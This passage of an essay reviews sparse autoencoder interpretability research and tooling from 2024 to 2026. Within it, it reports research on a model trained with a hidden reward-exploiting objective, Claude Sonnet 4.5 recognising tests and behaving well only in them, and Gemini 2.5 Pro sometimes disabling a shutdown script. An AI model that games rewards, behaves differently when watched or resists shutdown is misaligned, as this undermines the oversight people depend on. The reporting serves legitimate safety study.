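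They also argue that bad latents can still be useful for discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, a language model can mark where the concept occurs in the texts, and the researcher can discard the latent. The latent that responded to living rooms only in English is a poor detector because it misses French texts, but it can still lead the researcher to check whether living rooms matter, using texts in both languages.

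This argument works better for wrong suggestions than for missing ones. If the SAE has no latent for the concept that matters, the researcher never thinks to check it. Movva and colleagues tested for this on artificial data, where they had chosen which topics determined the outcome. Their method recovered the topics better than the methods they compared it with, by at least 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On real data, nobody knows how many good hypotheses the SAE missed.

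The claim softened during review. The first version was titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, the version published in 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, says that SAEs also have potential with known concepts and cites Arad and colleagues' work on steering as part of the evidence.

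### Finding flaws in datasets

Smith and colleagues' study of harmful requests had one positive result, the discovery of a flaw in its data. The team had taken harmless requests from one public dataset and harmful ones from another, and looked for latents that separated the two. One of the best latents responded to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while every harmful request was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team thought it might never have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless it had read through the data by hand.

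Kantamneni and colleagues found two flaws the same way. The first was in CoLA, a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that responded to ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and in many of those cases the labels seemed to be wrong. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote contradicted a quarter of the labels. Native English speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels in an earlier check.

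The other flaw was in a set of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that responded mainly to full stops separated the two fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82, because ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop and people's texts in a space.

The researchers then found both flaws without SAEs. Ordinary logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences in CoLA. When they ran the regression for the other dataset over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which revealed the flaw.

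The SAE's one remaining advantage was on the CoLA sentences whose labels looked wrong, where the single latent judged grammar more accurately than the regression, which had learned from those faulty labels. The SAE was trained without labels. But both the corrected labels and the latent came from language models, so they may share the same mistakes about grammar.

Kantamneni and colleagues name two remaining advantages of SAEs. An SAE can point to many separate problems at once, whereas a classifier gives only one overall pattern. Neuronpedia also already had tools for finding out what a latent responds to, while someone using a classifier would have to arrange this themselves. This is unusually direct evidence, from critics of SAEs, that existing tools encourage new uses by making them easy to try. Those tools are a good reason for someone checking a dataset this week to choose an SAE, but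 a weaker reason for a funder to pay for another suite, since the same money could put classifiers on a similar website.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Also in March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to produce whatever earns high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even where the graders are wrong. Four teams that did not know this then investigated the model. Three of them identified the objective, using methods that included SAEs, questioning the model and searching its training data. The SAEs were Anthropic's own, so this use did not depend on a public suite.

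The game is a better test of discovery than most, because the teams had a secret to find and the organisers knew the answer. But SAEs were only one of several methods that worked. In his exchange with Nanda, Marks said that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact words, had been a good baseline in the game. He took this almost entirely as evidence that interpretability is less needed, because training data was easier to understand by ordinary means than he had realised.

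The game may have made search look more effective than it usually is. Anthropic had taught the model about the graders' errors during training, so the training data described them. A search would probably find less if an objective arose without anyone writing it down. Also, only people who have the training data can search it, and most companies do not publish theirs. A latent in a model's activations might be the better clue in such cases, but the game did not test one.

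Nanda said the auditing game had helped persuade him that debugging was a good kind of practical task.

### Tracing circuits

Within days of Google DeepMind's March post, Anthropic published work on circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to find which latents were active and how strongly each influenced others and the final answer. They drew the result as a graph and removed weak connections until a person could read it.

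Peng and colleagues describe two of the findings. When asked for a rhyming couplet, the model wrote a first line ending in "grab it" and a second ending in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active as soon as the first line ended, which suggests that the model had already planned the rhyme. The researchers intervened on the latents to check this explanation. When asked to add 36 and 59, the model used some latents for the rough size of the sum, about 40 plus about 50, and others for its last digit, 5. Together these give 95.

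No simpler method could have done the same, because a probe can look for "rabbit" only after someone suggests it. But having no simpler method to compare against also makes the success harder to measure. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and readers see mostly the cases that worked.

Reactions at Google DeepMind were positive but cautious. One team member, commenting under the March post, liked that the work put effort into pruning and better tools and no longer claimed to find a model's true concepts. Arthur Conmy called the work exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before SAEs would make a real difference to safety.

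Anthropic's own tools were useless to outsiders without access to Claude. In May 2025, participants in the company's fellowship programme released an open version, made with Decode, Neuronpedia's parent organisation. Neuronpedia added pages where anyone could type a prompt and get a graph. One of the first models covered was Gemma 2 2B, whose graphs used transcoders that Google DeepMind had released with Gemma Scope nine months earlier.

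This use gained more than the other new ones from past spending on suites, because a method from a different company made Google DeepMind's free files more valuable. Neuronpedia also gained, because the graphs gave people a new reason to visit, and neither gain required anyone to defend an old decision.

### Whether the target moved

Someone looking for rescues should start with the dates:

| Use | Earlier sign of it | On Google DeepMind's list of August 2024? |
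|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis generation | SAEs trained on abstracts, August 2024 | No |
| Finding flaws in datasets | Anthropic's study of biology-related misuse, October 2024 | No |
| Auditing for hidden objectives | The hope of checking a model's concepts for danger, by 2022 | Not by name |
| Tracing circuits | Gemma Scope's SAEs for every layer, August 2024 | Yes, three problems |

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* came out on 5 February 2025, some weeks before the MIT probing study and Google DeepMind's change of course. Three of the uses were missing from the 2024 list, but someone had suggested each of them before the setback. The argument that discovery is what SAEs are good for appeared only afterwards.

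Defenders of the narrower claim can say that science usually works by narrowing claims as evidence comes in. A drug that fails against most infections but cures one is still worth selling for that one. Peng and colleagues had also never promised that SAEs would beat linear probes. They wanted to use SAEs to analyse text, and their method had worked.

The objection is that the new uses claim less and are held to a lower standard. Safety researchers had wanted a full list of a model's concepts, and a tool that offers some useful suggestions falls far short of that. Nanda acknowledged this when he called finding unknown concepts "a weaker claim alone", although he still thought it promising. A social scientist who gets 45 good hypotheses benefits even if the SAE missed a hundred more, but someone checking a model for dangerous plans has to worry about any it missed.

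Peng and colleagues also made their distinction between discovering unknown concepts and using known ones after seeing the results it separates, so it was bound to fit them. Other results fit less well. Simpler methods did well at finding flaws in datasets and at auditing, which are both discovery tasks. Jiang and colleagues also used their SAE to search for documents with a property the user had named, such as a certain tone, and it matched or beat ordinary embeddings even though the concept was known.

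Cost explains the successes about as well as the distinction does. In hypothesis generation and document comparison, the main competing methods had a language model read large amounts of text, which is slow and expensive, and the SAE did most of the sorting for much less. The SAE had little or no advantage over simple classifiers and search engines. If cost is the reason, the case for these uses will weaken as language models become cheaper to run, and it will be strongest for people with many documents and a small budget.

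## Gemma Scope 2, released after the research was cut back

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team released a second suite of SAEs, far larger than the first. The team had cut back its SAE research in March, and earlier in December it had published an essay urging researchers to try simple methods first.

The team needed a fresh reason to build a new suite because it would take more money and computing power, whereas an existing suite is already free to download.

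### What the second suite contains

Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3, a family of open models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size has a base model and a chat model. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes SAEs at the same three points in each layer as before, and transcoders on every layer.

They trained extra SAEs at four layers of each model, one of which is halfway through. The halfway layers are numbers 9, 13, 17, 24 and 31, so the five models have 18, 26, 34, 48 and 62 layers, or 188 in total. At every point the team trained SAEs of two sizes at two levels of sparsity, for both the base and the chat model:

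$$188\ \text{layers} \times 3\ \text{points} \times 2\ \text{sizes} \times 2\ \text{sparsity levels} \times 2\ \text{versions} = 4{,}512$$

The transcoders cover one point per layer instead of three but come in two designs, which adds another 3,008.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives the storage and parameter figures and describes the suite as, to the company's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. For the first suite, Lieberum and colleagues also published a figure for computing power.

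| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Layers in the fully covered models | 68 | 188 |
| SAEs for chat models | Three layers of the 9B model | Every layer of all five |
| Transcoders | 2B model only | Every layer of all five |
| Multi-layer models | None | Yes |
| Activations stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |
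| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Computing power | About 15% of what Gemma 2 9B took to train | Not published |

The storage figures use different units. Twenty pebibytes is about 22.5 petabytes, so the second suite needed roughly five times as much storage as the first.

The multi-layer models are of two kinds. A crosscoder is an SAE that works on several layers at once, so a single latent can represent a concept that persists from layer to layer. The team trained crosscoders for every model, on the four chosen layers. It trained cross-layer transcoders, the tool behind Anthropic's circuit graphs, only for the two smallest models. The number of parameters in such a transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, so going from 18 layers to 62 multiplies it by

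$$(62/18)^2 \approx 12$$

even before allowing for the larger model's longer lists of activations. This is probably why the bigger models have none.

McDougall and colleagues saved some compute by initializing the multi-layer models from trained single-layer ones. Simply joining SAEs from different layers produced many latents for the same concept, so they went through the layers in order and, each time they kept a latent, discarded its closest matches in later layers. A crosscoder trained this way kept directions fairly similar to its initial ones.

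### Repairs to the first suite

Some of the changes address complaints about the first suite. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were not trained on real conversations, which hurt their performance in the March study of harmful requests. For Gemma Scope 2, the team took user prompts from two public collections, had Gemma 3 answer them, and trained each base-model SAE further on these conversations. In March, Smith and colleagues had recommended adapting SAEs this way.

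The team also tried to reduce feature absorption. In the toy example, this would mean that the "France" latent doesn't activate on texts about French food because the more specific "French cooking" latent already covers them. Someone using the "France" latent to find texts about France would miss those. The team used Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, in which the first group of latents has to reconstruct the activations reasonably well on its own, then a larger group that includes the first has to do the same, and so on. This pushes the early latents towards general concepts that stay active even when a more specific latent also applies.

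The new suite therefore allows a fairer test of SAEs than the old one. Anyone who repeats the harmful-request study on Gemma 3 can use SAEs for every layer whose training included chat data. If those also perform worse than a linear probe, it will be harder to blame poor training.

McDougall and colleagues did not compare Gemma Scope 2's SAEs with simpler methods on downstream tasks. They report how well the SAEs reconstruct activations at each level of sparsity, how often latents are active, how well a language model can explain the latents, and how design choices affect the transcoders and multi-layer models. The team's own essay explains why comparisons with simpler methods matter.

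### The essay on pragmatic interpretability

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explained why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It was disappointed by the progress of more ambitious interpretability research, including its own, and now wanted to work directly on problems that affect whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well for people. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.

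The essay recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can test objectively on today's models and which track a goal they cannot test yet. Anthropic's auditing game, for example, tested whether researchers could find a hidden goal in a current model. But a bad proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would score perfectly on an easy test but miss real deception.

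The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic worked around this with a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the essay came out, that one prompt was about being in a test and the other about talking to a real user. The researchers subtracted the difference between the two prompts' activations from the model's own activations, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. SAEs did no better than this vector, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for concepts.

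The section on SAEs criticizes the team's own work in 2024. For months the team judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. It found designs with smaller errors but could not say how a smaller error would help, or how small the error needed to be. The team called this a significant tactical mistake. It learned much more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where SAE probes did worse than it expected.

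SAEs did help with discovery. Two researchers whom the team supervised in the MATS programme were using SAEs to study hallucinations, which are confident false statements by language models. They found latents they had not been looking for. Some were active when a prompt named something the model could recall facts about, and others were active when it named something the model could not. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to an easy question.

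The team concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. Peng and colleagues had made much the same distinction in June. The team said it had cut back SAE research "not because we thought the technique was useless", but because it thought the field was over-investing in it.

### Simple methods first

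The essay also recommends trying prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's chain of thought before more elaborate methods. The team had done this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, which sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Methods that use a model's internals took a lot of resources to apply to a model of that size, so the researchers read the chain of thought instead. They saw that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to give the shutdown priority, the model always complied.

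The team qualified this rule by adding that what counts as a simple method depends on what a researcher already has. Without that qualification, the rule would seem to leave little room for a suite of thousands of SAEs and transcoders. Someone who has trained cross-layer transcoders and can easily produce circuit graphs should treat them as "a standard tool". Publishing a suite can therefore make an elaborate method simple for everyone who downloads it.

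As with Neuronpedia's tools, this is a better reason to use a suite than to fund one. Elsewhere in the essay, the team welcomed work on infrastructure that would help other people with proxy tasks, "once issues are identified". That condition is more relevant to a funder, and Gemma Scope 2 partly meets it because the missing chat data was a known issue.

The suite is also easier for some people to use than for others. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post on an AI safety forum, the team warned that circuit analysis can require a very large amount of compute on the bigger models, and suggested using the smallest transcoders there.

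### The reasons for the release

McDougall and colleagues present the suite as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs" to study how models work and to trace circuits. They were also encouraged by the quality of the research the first suite made possible. Like Lieberum and colleagues, they mention the high cost of training a full suite.

Some of this surge had little to do with the first suite. The recent work they discuss at most length is Anthropic's research on cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic did with its own tools and model. A reader who wanted to try the method on an open model would have had good reason to ask for Gemma Scope 2 even if Gemma Scope had never existed.

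Google DeepMind says the first suite supported safety research on hallucination, on finding secrets that a model knows, and on training safer models. The hallucination work appears to be the MATS project described in the essay. The work on safer models appears to be another project the team supervised, in which two researchers removed unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning. The quality of these projects is a fair argument for the tools, but the projects are weak evidence of outside demand because some of the users were the team's own students.

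The team explains its position most plainly in the forum post, where it says it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", links to its reasons, and says it hopes the suite will still be useful to the community. The company's announcement does not mention the cutback. McDougall and colleagues say that their views on SAE research had changed over the past year, but they cite neither the March post nor the critical studies from MIT and Stanford. Someone who read only those two documents would not learn that SAEs had performed worse than simpler methods on several practical tasks.

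Google may also have wanted the suite for its own benefit. In the 2024 announcement, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that they hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research. The 2025 announcement is also partly promotional. It mentions that a Google model the same size as the largest Gemma 3 helped find a possible cancer therapy, but says the team did not train Gemma Scope 2 on that model.

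### The two lists of open problems

Like the first suite, the second came with a list of problems that outsiders might solve with it. The number fell from 25 to 22:

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding SAEs | 5 | 4 | New questions about multi-layer models and Matryoshka training within old problems |
| Practical tasks | 4 | 7 | Added explaining real failures such as hallucinations, removing accidental patterns, and auditing for hidden goals |
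| Red-teaming SAEs | 5 | 4 | Added tests against simple baselines; dropped the question of whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts |
| Circuit analysis | 3 | 3 | The same problems, one now with a comparison to Anthropic's findings on addition |
| Existing questions about models | 5 | 4 | Added whether SAEs can detect the traces that fine-tuning leaves |
| Improving SAEs | 3 | 0 | Dropped |

Eighteen of the 22 problems were already on the 2024 list, some in a longer form. The biggest change is that problems about SAEs themselves fell from 13 of 25 to 8 of 22, while practical tasks rose from 4 to 7. McDougall and colleagues explain that they had become more interested in circuits and in debugging strange behaviour, and less excited about new SAE designs. The list has no more problems on circuit analysis than before, but the suite now has transcoders for every layer of every model to support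 this work.

In 2024, all four practical tasks were listed under a heading that required comparison with fair baselines. The 2025 heading drops this requirement. Instead, one of the red-teaming problems is whether anyone can find downstream tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines, and how SAEs do on them. This is a more basic question, and a reasonable one after the results of early 2025. But a student who picks "detecting or fixing jailbreaks" from the new list no longer sees a reminder to also try a linear probe.

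Two of the remaining problems, detecting jailbreaks and comparing SAEs with steering vectors, are close to tasks on which SAEs had already done worse than other methods. The team widened the jailbreak problem to include explaining how jailbreaks succeed or fail, which better suited what it now thought SAEs were good at.

The list still leaves out analysing collections of texts. By December 2025 hypothesis generation and document comparison were among the most successful new uses of SAEs, and Smith and Nanda had supervised one of those projects. A team looking for anything to justify a second suite would probably have included them. But document analysis needs only one good SAE on one model, or one trained on the texts themselves, so it would have been a weak reason to cover 188 layers.

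### How the first suite could influence the second

The first suite could legitimately have affected the decision to build a second by making the second cheaper to build and more useful, but the money already spent on the first was not a reason to do so.

The work on the first Gemma Scope certainly made Gemma Scope 2 easier to build. McDougall and colleagues largely kept the earlier training method, including how it divided work among chips. They adapted the earlier software, and McDougall adapted the tutorial that Smith had written for the first suite. Five of the six authors had worked on Gemma Scope. The sixth, McDougall, did most of the project and wrote most of the paper.

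Users were also ready for Gemma Scope 2. Lin, Bloom and Tigges again built interactive demos, this time with displays of circuits. Neuronpedia's new demo page, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), directs beginners to the demo for the first suite, which already had introductory material. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, ARENA, a course in technical AI safety skills, would replace the 2024 SAEs in its exercises with the new ones.

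An invented example shows how much these advantages can matter. Suppose a second suite would cost 300 to build from nothing, or 200 with the old code. The audience from the first suite would raise the number of projects using the second from 60 to 150, and each project is worth 2. A rival method would be worth twice as much per project but has no code or audience yet.

| Option | Cost | Projects | Value of each | Net gain |
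|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second suite, after a first | 200 | 150 | 2 | 100 |
| The same suite, with no first | 300 | 60 | 2 | −180 |
| Tools for the rival method | 300 | 60 | 4 | −60 |

The second suite is worth building only because the first exists, but the cost of the first doesn't affect the decision. A sensible funder who ignored sunk costs would still choose to build the second.

The funder would also pass over the better method. If the rival had the same audience of 150 projects, its tools would bring a net gain of 300, three times as much as the second suite. It lacks that audience because nobody has built its first set of tools. This is lock-in again, now affecting builders instead of users, and it tends to get stronger when demand for one suite is cited as a reason to build the next. Demand is good evidence that people want tools, but some of those people would have wanted tools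 for another method if those had been built first.

Most of the methods that outperformed SAEs in 2025 don't need a shared suite of tools, so the release of Gemma Scope 2 diverted only attention from them. Gemma Scope 2 would be a stronger example of lock-in if the same computing power could have built shared tools for another compute-intensive method, such as the weight decomposition that Sharkey's group had taken up.

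Escalation of commitment fits the facts less well. People who escalate usually defend their original decision, but this team publicly called its 2024 SAE work a tactical mistake in the same month as the release. It moved its own research elsewhere and offered the suite to others. Escalation can also appear as sincere optimism, as it did in Arkes and Blumer's plane study, and the essay's praise of SAEs for discovery might partly reflect such optimism. But Peng and colleagues, who had no suite to defend, also concluded that SAEs are useful for discovery.

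The release also shows that a laboratory can keep publishing tools for a method after it loses interest in that method. Google paid for these tools when its own team had less use for them, so this looks more like funding a public good than protecting an investment. The benefit to Gemma's reputation may have helped make the release possible.

### When the work began

The date of the decision would help to choose between these explanations, but none of the documents published with the suite gives it. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, the month in which the team announced its cutback. The technical paper's cover is dated 16 September 2025, but the paper cites another from October, so the text changed after the cover date. The team compared its circuit graphs using a method that Anthropic published days after the March announcement, so at least that part of the work came after the cutback.

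If Google approved the suite before March, the release might have been the completion of an old plan. Some of the cost might already have been sunk by then, so finishing could make sense even if starting again would not. If Google approved it later, the team or its managers knew about the bad results when they chose to build a new suite, and must have expected it to be worth its full cost to somebody.

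The team also did not publish how much computing power it used, who approved the spending, which other projects competed for the same resources, or how many researchers had asked for a second suite. The forum post and the essay describe what the team thought in December, after it had finished the suite.

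## Which methods the shared tools served in 2026

By October 2026, Gemma Scope 2 had been public for ten months. In that time Neuronpedia, which hosts it, added several methods that do not use SAEs, while other people kept training SAEs for new models. The four routes from past spending to new uses would lead to different choices about which methods to support.

### New methods on Neuronpedia

Lin made Neuronpedia's code public in March 2025 so that researchers could run their own copies and write features for the main site. He said that each collaboration had added something everyone could use, but that his team lacked the engineering time to do many of them.

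The site already had an alternative to SAEs. When Neuronpedia added AxBench, it let visitors search "concepts", which are directions that Wu and colleagues had learned from labelled examples. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site's blog, dates the main additions since then:

| Date | Addition | Developer | Uses SAEs or transcoders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Circuit graphs | Anthropic fellows | Yes |
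| January 2026 | Assistant Axis | Anthropic fellows | No |
| January 2026 | Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Yes |
| April 2026 | Circuit graphs that include attention | OpenMOSS, Fudan University | Yes |
| April 2026 | Weight-sparse transformer | OpenAI | No |
| May 2026 | Natural Language Autoencoders | Anthropic | No |
| June 2026 | HeadVis, for browsing attention heads | Anthropic | No |
| July 2026 | Jacobian Lens | Anthropic | No |

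The Assistant Axis is a single direction in a chat model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual helpful character. Neuronpedia's demo caps the activations so that they cannot drift too far along this direction, and shows answers from both a capped and an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the capped model gives less harmful and less sycophantic answers, though they expect that users can still break it.

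OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer is a language model for Python code in which most of the weights are zero. Few connections remain, so people can try to interpret the neurons directly. Neuronpedia shows the model's neurons with automatic labels, much as it did for GPT-2 Small in 2023. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) warn in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that nobody has fully validated this work.

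### Descriptions in place of latents

Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) work differently from SAEs despite the similar name. One language model reads a list of activations and describes them in English. A second model turns the description back into activations, and the developers train the pair so that the result resembles the original. An NLA produces a few paragraphs of text instead of an SAE's short list of active latents, so nobody has to label its output afterwards.

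Lin and Chanin (2026), however, warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLAs confabulate, and ask for reliability tests that are hard to game. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a system in which one part compresses a model's activations into a few concepts that people can inspect, and another part answers questions about the model using only those concepts. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they solve superposition. The idea behind SAEs may therefore be useful in future systems that don't use the existing suites.

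NLAs may also help label the latents in existing SAE suites. Lin and Chanin fed the directions of SAE latents for Gemma 3 27B into an NLA, which sometimes wrote a reasonable label. They called the experiment very unscientific and said they had "no idea why this (sometimes) works". If the method can be made reliable, it would help with the poor labels on Neuronpedia, one of the weaknesses that AxBench exposed.

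### A cheap rival

The Jacobian Lens, or J-lens, translates the activations at a model's middle layers into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. An older method, the logit lens, reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains that the layers may represent things differently, which the J-lens is supposed to correct for.

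In an example on Neuronpedia, someone asks a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the J-lens ranks "spiders" first. The model seems to have computed the intermediate step in its activations. The GPT-2 post reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method's results on that older model.

A J-lens needs very little data. According to *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an online demo, the released lenses use 1,000 prompts, and about 100 are enough for a useful first attempt. Even at 1,000 tokens per prompt, 1,000 prompts would total a million tokens, while Google DeepMind trained each SAE in the first Gemma Scope on at least 4 billion. A J-lens probably takes more computing per token, though, so the gap in total computing would be somewhat smaller.

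Neuronpedia extended the J-lens to 10 more models within a week of its launch and offered ready-made lenses for 36 models. NLAs were available for only three models by July. Anthropic had trained two of the NLAs, and a volunteer had trained the third for a small Qwen model. The Qwen NLA handled simple concepts, but Neuronpedia could not get it to show the model planning a poem.

This difference fits the account of lock-in. In the earlier invented example, a group working alone would switch methods if the rival's tools cost less than 6 units, and the J-lens seems to cost less than the equivalent threshold. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, posted on LessWrong, calls it a cheap upgrade to the logit lens, and the reviewer planned to train a set of lenses for the models their team used most. But this is one person's plan, and the reviewer may never have relied on SAEs. A better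 test would be a group that had used SAEs for years and dropped them when the lenses appeared.

AI coding tools may weaken lock-in further by making it cheaper to write software for a new method. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that building a new interpretability tool often took only a few dollars and a good prompt. Coding tools do much less to reduce the computation needed to train a suite.

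### Why the platform adapted more easily than the suites

In August 2026 Lin released interp-engine, the software that runs Neuronpedia's J-lenses, NLAs, circuit graphs and steering. It can read or change a running model's activations at 34 standard points, which have the same names in GPT-2 and Gemma 4. By the developer's own measurement, it processes over 40 times as much text as the widely used Transformers library on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open model (Lin 2026, *Introducing*). The software also has to work for future methods, and its fast reading of activations will probably be useful for them.

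A trained SAE is much less adaptable. Its directions are specific to one point in one model and are of little use for studying an unrelated model. Researchers can still find new uses for it, as they did for Gemma Scope's transcoders when circuit graphs arrived, but they can't turn it into a J-lens. If researchers lost interest in sparse latents, the suite Google DeepMind paid to train would have little value left, while Neuronpedia could keep its database, search tools and servers. A larger share of Gemma Scope's cost than of Neuronpedia's is therefore sunk.

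The platform's history supports one prediction of the upkeep route, that a website will host whatever attracts users. Anthropic may also have influenced what the site hosts. Neuronpedia now lists the company among its supporters, though Lin did not mention it when he thanked funders and collaborators in March 2025. Five of the nine releases featured on the home page come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. The company may have funded the site because it was already hosting Anthropic's work, or the funding may have encouraged the collaborations. Either way, the site's income no longer gives it much reason to defend SAEs in particular, and may give it a reason to favour Anthropic's methods.

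### How many people use the tools

Few figures measure the use of SAEs directly. On 14 April 2026, Neuronpedia's code had 794 stars and 98 forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy that people usually make to change the code. Neither number counts the people who browse the website or download an SAE, and both cover all of Neuronpedia, not only its SAEs.

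Downloads would be a better measure, but the model-sharing site Hugging Face does not track them for Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* files, so downloads of the lenses cannot be compared directly with downloads of the SAE suites.

Neuronpedia hosted 11 models in March 2025 and 40 by the autumn of 2026, counting base and chat versions separately. Its data grew from over four terabytes to over five in the same period. Gemma Scope 2 added more than 64 million latents. These figures measure how much material contributors supplied and don't measure how many people looked at it.

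Contributions to SAELens, the software library for SAEs, are more informative because they take effort. In July 2026 Neuronpedia reported a surge in contributions and thanked four people besides David Chanin, the library's main developer. Four is a small number, but some people were still willing to work on SAE software more than a year after Google DeepMind's cutback.

### What people did with Gemma Scope 2

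Chopra (2026), an independent researcher, used the suite in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* to study what further training changes inside a model. Chopra trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks, including maths problems and refusing harmful requests. Each task had 2,000 training examples, except calling software tools, which had 50.

Chopra compared each model before and after training, including one trained on logical inference. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

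| Layer | Activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The activations had barely changed direction, but the latents looked very different. Chopra then found the main directions in which the activations had moved, fetched the labels of the most affected latents from Neuronpedia, and had a language model sort them into seven groups, including code and safety. Training on refusals affected the early layers more than the other tasks did.

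The gap between the two columns may exaggerate the change, because latents switch on and off at a threshold. In the toy SAE introduced earlier, the input (3, 4.5) gives "French cooking" a score of 5.4, just above the threshold of 5. The input (2.6, 4.2) has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the first, but its score is 4.92, so the latent switches off and the SAE's output is empty. Moving the activations the same distance in a random direction would show how much of the change in the latents comes from these thresholds.

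Chopra's comparison with the activations is useful, but it does not test SAEs against a simpler way of finding what training changed. For example, a linear probe for refusals at each layer might also have revealed the effect on early layers.

Two other projects show the range of uses, though, like Chopra's paper, they are not a survey. Melissa Wessel built NP-Feature-Compare, a website that displays two latents side by side. Its example pairs one from the base version of Gemma 3 4B with one from the chat version. Lin and Chanin ran a labelling experiment and compared the results with labels from an ordinary language model. Neither project set out to test whether SAEs were the best tool.

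Small projects like these are to be expected if shared tools make SAEs easy to try. Chopra worked on one of the smallest models with free SAEs and labels. The paper also addresses a question close to one on Google DeepMind's 2025 list, whether SAEs can detect the traces of fine-tuning. Chopra studied three of the four layers for which the suite has extra SAEs. In its instructions, Google DeepMind recommends those four layers for everything except full circuit analysis, so most users need only a small part of what the company trained.

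Older suites also remained in use. Jørgensen and Hansen ran their 2026 steering study on Gemma 2, which was then nearly two years old. A finished suite takes no more work to use once its model is out of date. It is too early to tell whether interest will fade, as the cheap-trial route predicts.

### New SAEs in 2026

People also paid to train new SAEs. Neuronpedia added the following in 2026:

| Language models | Who trained the SAEs |
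|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (Qwen Scope) | Alibaba, which makes Qwen |
| Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 7B | David Chanin |
| Qwen 3, four sizes | Adam Karvonen |
| Olmo 3 32B | Bartosz Cywiński |

Most of these are far smaller projects than Gemma Scope. The SAEs that Neuronpedia added in May for Qwen 3, Olmo 3 32B and three Qwen 3.5 models each cover one layer near the middle of the model. Training an SAE like this now takes fairly little compute. Researchers in Moscow trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B in about 12 hours each on a single graphics card. They used 500 million tokens, an eighth of the minimum for Gemma Scope.

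Escalation of commitment predicts that the people who have invested most in a method will stay with it longest. Chanin, who develops SAELens, and Karvonen, who helped create SAEBench, fit that prediction. But their experience also makes it easier for them to train an SAE than for almost anyone else, so the little effort needed to try one explains their choice equally well. Escalation is a poor explanation for Alibaba, which had no well-known earlier suite to justify. Like Google, it may have wanted more researchers to study its models.

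After Jørgensen and Hansen published their reply to AxBench, an adviser of two of the AxBench researchers publicly accused SAE supporters, not entirely seriously, of rescuing a failed method. He wrote the lyrics of the song *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), in which he accused them of scaling back the claim and changing the name. He then added a verse mocking his own side's methods for balance.

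In June 2026, a month after releasing NLAs, Anthropic's team published a fellowship programme note in *Circuits Updates* (2026) about SAEs for whole turns of a conversation. The note calls SAEs "a valuable tool". Lock-in does not easily explain this continued work, since the company was evidently able to build an alternative while it kept improving SAEs.

### Do SAEs do better than partly random ones?

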